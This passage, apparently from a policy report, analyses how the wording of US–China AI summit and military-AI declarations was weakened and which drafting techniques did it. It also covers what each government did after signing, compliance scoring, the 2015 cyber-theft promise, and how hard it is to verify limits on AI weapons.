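The civil and military texts moved in opposite directions on severe risk. The wording in civil summit statements went from catastrophe to "security aspects" in just over two years. In the same period, the REAIM military summits added a reference to loss of control, which was not in the text endorsed in The Hague, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the newer text.

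The wording on human control was strongest in Seoul, where REAIM (2024) called for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "critical" lets a government use AI in steps it considers less important, but GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) left it out, shortening the phrase to "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". The A Coruña text dropped the phrase "human control" two months after the General Assembly had demanded human control of nuclear command systems. The United States had voted against that demand, and China had abstained.

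The New Delhi declaration promises respect for "national sovereignty" and "national laws" and does not mention human rights or international law. The REAIM endorsers listed the applicable law more specifically in Seoul, then dropped the UN Charter from the list in A Coruña, and nobody seems to have explained why. The Charter limits when a state may use force, whereas humanitarian law governs how it fights, so the list no longer covers whether AI might help to start an unlawful war.

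The clause on access for poorer countries is the only one that remained recognisable throughout. India was the first developing country to host the series, but its text does not use the words "developing countries", "capacity building" or "digital divide". "Developing countries" implies who should receive help and who should provide it, while "all countries" does not. China also calls itself a developing country, which gives American officials a reason to prefer "all countries", though it is not known whether they asked for the change.

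### Techniques

#### Deleting a clause

The Paris declaration does not mention the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that the drafters had dropped a reference to it. The deletion suited China, which was not a member of the network, and probably also the new American administration, but it is not clear that either asked for it.

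#### Choosing a weaker verb

An early draft of the Paris statement, seen by MLex, said that governments had "committed to a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary promises made at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. In the final text, they only "note" those promises.

Transformer's *Leaked* printed a 30 January 2025 draft that already has "note", so the cut was made at least eleven days before the summit opened. Very little changed after that. In the 7 February draft that the Council of the European Union circulated, one sentence about other forums became a claim to have "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. That sentence later returned to its January wording.

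#### Adding "as appropriate" or "voluntary"

The Bletchley signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. Each government decides what is appropriate, so it can choose never to act without breaking its commitment. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the declaration. In New Delhi, India preferred the word "voluntary", which occurs ten times in a text of about two pages.

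The A Coruña text has more elaborate qualifications. Its endorsers invite states to build confidence "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" by sharing information "where consistent with national security". Even with these qualifications, neither the United States nor China joined.

#### Choosing a word that each side can read its own way

The signatories in New Delhi called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", and it can refer to a reliable machine or a politically stable country. An American official can read "secure" as protection from hackers, while a Chinese official can take it to include control over what a chatbot tells the public.

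"Human-centred" is just as flexible. In the G20 principles of 2019 it introduces a passage on human rights and democratic values. In China's submission to the UN on military AI, the similar phrase "people-centered" introduces human responsibility for weapons. Conversely, Washington and Beijing used different names, "SI" and "AI", for the subject of the same dialogue.

#### Moving substance to another document

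In Seoul the organisers split the outcome into a leaders' declaration, an annex on the science of AI safety and a ministerial statement for a wider group, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A government could therefore join the ministerial statement without endorsing the annex, in which the leaders promised openness and reciprocity in safety research, but China endorsed none of the three documents.

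India used a looser version of this technique, which both powers accepted, when it put the detail into charters, playbooks and guiding principles.

#### Leaving a subject out

France used a footnote to limit its statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The copy on the Canadian prime minister's website lacks the footnote. The statement still refers to humanitarian law, even though that law applies only in armed conflict.

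None of the six summit texts mentions export controls. The Seoul Blueprint comes closest, in its paragraph on keeping military AI from "irresponsible actors", which also protects "equitable access" to civil AI. This wording uses another technique, giving each side half a sentence, but China still declined to endorse the Blueprint.

### Studies of the wording

A count of a few words in the main text of the three civil summit declarations shows how far the vocabulary moved:

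| Word | Bletchley | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| "human rights" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The Bletchley declaration is longer than the other two, but not by enough to explain the difference. *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes the same comparison and concludes that the New Delhi text promises growth and diffusion instead of restraint. Word counts are a crude measure, because a text can use "risk" often and require nothing, as parts of the Bletchley declaration do.

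*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) uses a more systematic method. It examines 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher closely read six of them (the EU's AI Act, an EU ethics guideline, and documents from the OECD, the G20, the UN and UNESCO) and labelled each important concept. A topic-modelling program called BERTopic then grouped similar sentences in all 13, and two members of the team named the groups. The combined list has 157 concepts. Of the 75 that the legal researcher found, 18 (about a quarter) appear in all six documents.

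That overlap supports the idea that governments share a core vocabulary, but it does not measure compromise between the United States and China. Eight of the 13 documents come from the EU, where neither country has a vote, and the UN document is an expert body's report, which governments did not negotiate. None of the 13 is an AI summit or REAIM text.

Other research asks whether the same word means the same thing in different capitals. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed policy documents from the United States, China and the EU dating from 2023 to 2025, including President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair:

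*score* = ln [ *p*(x, y) ÷ (*p*(x) × *p*(y)) ] ÷ −ln *p*(x, y)

Here *p*(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and *p*(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always occur together. For example, if "safety" is in 10 per cent of windows, "robustness" in 5 per cent and both in 2 per cent, they occur together four times as often as expected by chance, and the score is about 0.35.

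In the American texts, the terms closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, the terms closest to *anquan* were "stability" (0.242), "evaluation/testing" (0.226) and "rights/interests" (0.225). In the EU's texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517). Guo and Zhang conclude that the United States, China and the EU are governing different things under the same name, and that rivalry alone cannot explain why their rules diverge.

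The American result is clear, but the Chinese one is less so, because "stability" is only slightly ahead of "testing", which an American engineer would also associate with safety. The study also compares documents that each government wrote for itself, so it shows why a word such as "safe" is useful for drafting a joint text, but not that negotiators chose it for that reason. The executive order in the American sample is no longer in force, so the associations may have changed under President Trump.

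### Whether rivalry does the thinning

Many commentators blame weak texts on competition between the United States and China. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, attributes the move away from safety to the two countries' race for dominance.

The existing dispute over chips did not stop the two governments from both accepting the Bletchley warning, two weeks after Washington had tightened its export controls. China also endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, which both mention human rights, so a host did not have to leave the subject out to get China's endorsement, although China may have objected to stronger wording in drafts that are not public. Drafters have also weakened texts in talks that did not include China. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a Euractiv report that the United States was pushing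 to weaken an international AI treaty. That treaty, the Council of Europe's convention, was negotiated without China and leaves each party to choose how to apply its rules to private companies.

The A Coruña text is further evidence that rivalry between the United States and China is not the main reason wording is weakened. Neither country endorsed it, yet it is weaker on the use of force than the Seoul Blueprint, which the United States did endorse. Spain may have softened the text to attract them. But three of its endorsers have nuclear weapons and their own reasons for not wanting the text to mention those weapons.

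#### Large membership

A larger group should produce a less substantial text, as the worked example shows. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) argues that inviting more than 90 countries makes a summit more legitimate but harder to manage, which can prevent concrete results. It raises the possibility of a small informal group of the most advanced AI nations. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, drew a similar lesson from the Kyoto Protocol and argued that overcoming Underdal's law requires fewer participants, chosen for their importance.

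The size of a group explains little of this record, however. All 193 members of UNESCO accepted a statement against mass surveillance in 2021, and the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which the United States drafted, had a stronger passage on human rights than any of the three summit declarations. APEC has only 21 members, yet its leaders replaced "AI" with a vaguer term in 2026. A small group of the countries with the most advanced AI would not have helped either, because it would have included both the United States and China.

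#### The host's aims

The host chooses the subject and writes the draft. Britain wanted a summit on the dangers of frontier AI and got a declaration about them. The French summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Her view is enough to explain the weak safety language in Paris, even without an American or Chinese objection. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), India built its summit around "People, Planet, and Progress" and made the practical effects of AI the main subject.

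European governments also helped shape the Paris text. The European Commission showed drafts to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, asked for written comments and revised the text in response, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In early February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that successive drafts had scaled back human rights, job protection and environmental concerns, and had given the UN more prominence and the OECD less. The shift in prominence from the OECD to the UN was closer to China's preferences than to Washington's, since China belongs to the UN but not to the OECD.

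Still, the host's aims cannot explain everything that is missing from the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. When India hosted the G20 in September 2023, under the same prime minister, the leaders' declaration listed human rights, safety and human oversight among the issues to address. None of these is in the 2026 declaration. The two meetings had different purposes, but the biggest change between them was in American policy.

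The Times reported, according to RUSI, that the United States had insisted that the Paris statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. France left out only existential risk, and the United States did not join the statement. A year later, India left out existential risk and the UN and said little about the environment, and the United States endorsed the statement. India may have arrived at this wording by itself, but it closely matches the reported conditions.

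#### Company interests

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that American support for the New Delhi declaration showed its agenda was "AI-industry approved" (*Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The declaration does endorse "industry-led voluntary measures", which companies generally prefer to regulation.

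It is harder to show that companies caused the wording. Companies want different things, and the head of Anthropic, among others, criticised the Paris summit for neglecting safety. The Trump administration also has its own reasons for favouring industry, so a phrase that suits companies may have come from American diplomats. Companies had less at stake in these texts than in domestic law, since even a strongly worded declaration would not have bound them.

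#### What is left for rivalry

A change in one government's policy therefore explains the loss of wording on rights, the UN and the environment better than hostility between the two governments does. Rivalry contributed indirectly, since American officials distrust the UN partly because they fear Chinese influence there.

The need for both signatures affects wording, but its more direct effect is to keep some subjects out of drafts altogether. No host has circulated a clause limiting how much computing power a country may use to train AI, or one settling which chips the United States may withhold from China. A host who wants both countries to sign knows that at least one would refuse. Researchers cannot measure this effect by comparing drafts, because there is no earlier wording.

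## What the two governments did after signing

There is little evidence that endorsing an AI statement has changed what the United States or China does. Both have taken steps that match texts they endorsed, but most of these steps began earlier or served aims the government already had, so they may have happened anyway.

### Why an informal promise might or might not matter

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it places no burden on the sender and the listener cannot check it. An AI declaration without inspections comes close to this. Suppose 20 of 40 governments intend to test their military AI carefully. If all 40 endorse a text promising careful tests, an observer learns nothing from the list of endorsers, because one picked at random still has a 50 per cent chance of being careful. If endorsers had to admit inspectors, perhaps the 20 careful governments and only four of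 the others would join, which would raise the chance to 20 in 24, or 83 per cent.

Lipson (1991) argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that governments often choose informal agreements because they stake less on them. A treaty makes a promise more believable by putting a country's reputation behind it, while an informal agreement is more ambiguous and easier to give up. Lipson did not think this made informal agreements trivial, since the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with one. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman still finds the choice puzzling, because states have few ways to enforce promises against each other, yet often make their own promises less credible by leaving out monitoring or dispute settlement.

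Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, are more hopeful. They compare agreements by how precise they are, how strongly they bind, and how much authority they give an outside body. "Soft" agreements are weak in at least one of these respects, but they are easier to reach and let governments learn about a problem before accepting firmer rules. An official who wants a budget for testing can cite the agreement to the finance ministry, and an ally can ask why the tests have not happened. After some years, testing may become routine.

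| Text | Precision | Binding in law | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Low | No | None |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Higher, with steps such as audit trails | No | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Mixed | No | UNESCO collects members' reports |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | High | Yes | An organisation with inspectors |

Some agreements need no enforcement. The legal scholars Guzman and Meyer point to coordination problems, where each side wants to do what the other does and only needs a shared reference point. For example, two navies that want to avoid collisions will both use an agreed signal. The 2026 channel for AI incidents partly fits this description, but limits on weapons do not, because each side could gain by secretly breaking them.

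States can also comply with an agreement that hasn't changed what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states keep most of their agreements, but argued that they often do so because the agreements require little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose a government would test 80 of its 100 AI systems without any agreement. If it promises to test 80 and does so, it complies fully, but the promise has changed nothing. If it promises to test 95 and tests 90, it breaks its promise but tests ten more systems than it would have without one. They define an agreement's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating.

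### The American AI Safety Institute

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. The Biden administration must have planned the institute before endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, so the declaration cannot have caused it. The summit may still have helped by giving officials a deadline and an audience. Britain announced its own institute at about the same time.

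The institute survived the change of president, but its name and purpose changed. The new administration left it out of the Paris summit. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement of the new name kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June, the name no longer included "safety", and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

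In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". CAISI's new tasks include:

- making voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing their models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- evaluating the AI systems of adversaries, including for hidden "backdoors"
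- helping industry to develop voluntary standards
- representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology by foreign governments

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift in the institute's focus towards the potential of commercial AI, while safety evaluations continued. An interagency group that tests models for national security risks has kept growing under the renamed institute, CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It includes experts from the departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency.

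The administration kept the testing despite its hostility to the language of Bletchley Park, but any American government would want to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The continued testing therefore doesn't show that the summit established a lasting practice, though a supporter of informal agreements could read it that way. Lutnick justified the work on grounds of national security and innovation, and his statement does not mention any summit. The tasks that best fit the Bletchley text are also those the United States had the strongest reasons of its own to continue, while the international role now includes resisting foreign rules.

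### Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons

The United States adopted its own rules on autonomous weapons more than ten years before it asked other countries to endorse similar ones. The Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, known as Directive 3000.09, in 2012. It reissued the directive with effect from 25 January 2023, three weeks before the United States presented its Political Declaration on military AI in The Hague.

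The older directive required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before the Pentagon developed them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the directive did not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. The 2023 version is 24 pages instead of 15, with a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it allows waivers and does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

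American compliance with the Political Declaration was therefore high from the start, for the reason Downs and his co-authors give: the United States had promised to follow its own policy. The declaration might have had more effect on the roughly 60 other endorsers, many of which had no such policy.

Nuclear weapons policy is a better American example of a promise becoming a rule. In October 2024 the Biden administration copied the wording on human control, nearly unchanged, from its 2022 promise with Britain and France into a framework for national security agencies that accompanied a presidential memorandum on AI. The same administration wrote both texts, so it may have intended the rule from the beginning. Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes, and told officials to write new policy. It is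 unclear whether they will keep the nuclear rule, though Congress has separately put a related principle into law.

Trump's replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dates from 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to civil liberties.

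The Pentagon is also reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to choose a commander by 7 January. The command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

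None of this violates any international text the United States has endorsed, because those texts allow autonomous weapons and mainly call for care in building and using them. Congress could impose firmer limits. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

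### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

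The Political Declaration would not have helped Anthropic much, because its endorsers did not promise to avoid autonomous weapons. The government's refusal does not prove that it wants machines to choose targets without human judgement, since officials can object to a supplier's veto over military operations and still keep the Pentagon's own rules. But the Pentagon can change those rules by itself, while a contract would have given the company a right to complain. In February 2026, the month of the dispute, the administration endorsed the loosely worded New Delhi declaration but rejected a specific restriction that someone else might enforce.

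### What China has done

China also had binding rules on AI before it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies offering services to the public that could influence opinion must assess the security of those services and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require content to reflect "core socialist values". Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, and an amended cybersecurity law with an article on AI took effect in January 2026.

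These laws go further than anything in the summit declarations, and the government can punish companies that break them. The declarations probably don't explain the laws, since controlling information was a priority for China's leaders long before 2023. When a Chinese technical committee published an AI safety framework in September 2024, it presented the framework as a way to carry out China's own text, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

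Similar rules in the two countries do not show that a joint statement produced them, because engineers and regulators in both countries face many of the same faults in the same kinds of system and may arrive at similar answers independently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents, including company policies, and found shared concerns about reliability and transparency.

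The summits may have had more influence on China's institutions. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese researchers presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to safety institutes abroad. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, not a new government laboratory. China had no obvious body to send to meetings of such institutes, and would have had less reason to name one if other governments had not founded theirs. But the Bletchley text did not ask for such a body.

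China has been active in capacity building, though much of the public record consists of further promises. In May 2024 it agreed with Arab states to build ten joint laboratories, some of them for AI, and offered to support research visits by 50 Serbian scientists over three years. In July 2026 Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years. Counting the people trained will be easier than finding out whether they can use what they learned without buying Chinese systems.

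#### Military AI in procurement records

Chinese officials call for restraint in military AI, but the armed forces have been buying it for years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tracked these purchases through public procurement notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, for uses including autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and maintenance. It estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024, many of them to private companies and universities.

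China endorsed the REAIM Call to Action in February 2023, between the two sets of records. The totals cannot show whether the endorsement affected its purchases, because the researchers selected contracts in different ways and China does not publish secret purchases. The notices show that China kept buying military AI, which the Call to Action had not asked it to stop doing. They contain little about the promises China did make, such as keeping humans responsible for decisions. For example, a notice may list a drone's software without mentioning who approves its attacks.

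### Compliance scores

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto publishes the best-known scores for how well governments keep summit promises. Its analysts choose a few promises from each summit and search public documents for evidence that members acted on them. They score each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none or for doing the opposite. They convert the average score *S* into a percentage, 50 × (*S* + 1), so 0 becomes 50 per cent.

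| G20 promise | United States | China | Average of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 2021: carry out the G20 AI Principles | +1 | +1 | 73% |
| New Delhi, 2023: promote cooperation and discussion on AI governance | +1 | +1 | 100% |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024: make digital platforms more transparent | 0 | +1 | 79% |

The Rome score is based on the strictest test. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) required "strong action", such as money or new laws, on all five of the recommendations to governments that accompany the principles. Some of the action also had to help small firms. Only ten of the 20 members passed. But those recommendations have little to do with whether AI systems are safe or respect human rights. The lead analyst worked at a Russian state academy, although Russia scored only 0.

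The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members full marks for the New Delhi promise. The leaders had promised only cooperation and discussion, and the report counted verbal support as action, so a government could comply with one non-binding text by endorsing another. China's score rests partly on its endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration and its 2024 talks with the United States in Geneva. The evidence for the United States includes the same talks and the Seoul declarations.

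For the Rio score, the G20 Research Group assessed members on a promise about digital platforms. None of the 13 promises selected from that summit dealt mainly with AI.

Scores for the G7, which does not include China, are just as high. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reported an average score of 92 per cent for promises on AI and concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. That average covers four of the 127 promises he counted on AI and quantum technology since 2018. One of the four, a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100 per cent.

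The scores for all subjects may be more informative about the United States than those for AI. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025) ranked the United States last of 21 members in the first months after the summit, with 31 per cent, and gave China 65 per cent. Biden had made those promises in November 2024, but Trump was in office for most of the period. The G7 Research Group gave the United States 73 per cent on the promises of the 2025 G7 summit, which Trump's own government had negotiated. The subjects and periods differ, but the gap is what one would expect if a government mainly keeps promises that match its existing policy.

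### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

The closest precedent for an AI promise between the two countries is the promise on cyber theft that Presidents Obama and Xi made in Washington on 25 September 2015. Each said that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. Like most AI statements, this was not a treaty and provided for no inspections, but the governments agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year. In November 2015 the G20 leaders adopted a similar promise.

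Under the promise, both governments could still spy for military and political purposes, so whether a theft violated it depended on what the thief wanted the information for. That could be hard to determine if hackers copied the design of a jet engine, for example, because both China's air force and a Chinese airliner manufacturer could use it.

Security companies could count break-ins on their customers' networks. Within weeks, the American firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to China had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies, the first a day after the announcement. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, another American security firm, examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that the firm suspected of working from China or for its government. It found that successful break-ins had dropped sharply, although 13 of the groups were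 still active against companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise.

The fall had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye also found it in 25 other countries, most of which had no such agreement with China. Both facts suggest that much of the cause lay elsewhere, and researchers have proposed several explanations:

- *American pressure.* The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.
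- *Changes inside China.* Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to steal for private clients.
- *Better concealment.* Some of the work moved from the armed forces to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled and harder to detect. On this view, part of the fall was in what companies noticed.
- *The promise itself.* It gave Chinese leaders a reason to discipline hackers they already found embarrassing.

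More than one of these explanations could be true. American pressure may have led to both the promise and the fall in break-ins, in which case the two would have coincided even if the promise itself had no effect. Researchers also cannot tell how many break-ins there would have been in 2016 without the promise.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, though he thought attacks had fallen for a time. A month later the United States charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies in many countries and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two governments were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping American goodwill.

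The cyber promise had several advantages that AI statements lack. It forbade a particular act, the victims had a reason to look for violations, private firms published what they found, and the United States had threatened a penalty. Even so, specialists disagree about whether it worked. Compliance is much harder to measure when an AI declaration asks governments to "promote" trustworthy systems.

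### What outsiders could check

Some promises about AI would be fairly easy to check, while others would need access that neither government has offered.

| Promise | What would show that a government kept it | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a testing institute | Staff, budget and published results | Tests it keeps secret |
| Train people from poorer countries | Numbers of places and graduates | Whether the training was useful |
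| Report serious AI incidents | Test messages, and warnings about incidents that cross borders | Accidents that stay inside one country |
| Limit the computing power used for training | Satellite images and power use of large data centres; records of chip sales | What the chips are computing |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Published policy and law | How much leaders rely on software |
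| Keep humans in control of other weapons | Published rules, training and test records | Who approved a particular attack |

Companies keep much of their work secret, but each government can download the other country's open-weight models and test their safeguards without permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. The strongest American models are not open, so Chinese testers can use them only as far as the companies allow. Neither government can test the safeguards inside the other country's company laboratories.

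Limits on autonomous weapons are especially difficult to verify because the same machine can operate with or without human approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operator makes the final decision to attack. An inspector who took the drone apart would learn that it could act alone, but not whether commanders allowed it to. Commanders could also change their rules the day after the inspection.

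Battlefield evidence does not always show whether a weapon chose its own targets. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters without needing a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this. To settle such a case, investigators would need the drone's software and its records of the attack, including any human commands. The states that endorsed Pathways to Action recommended that armed forces keep such records, but did not agree to share them.
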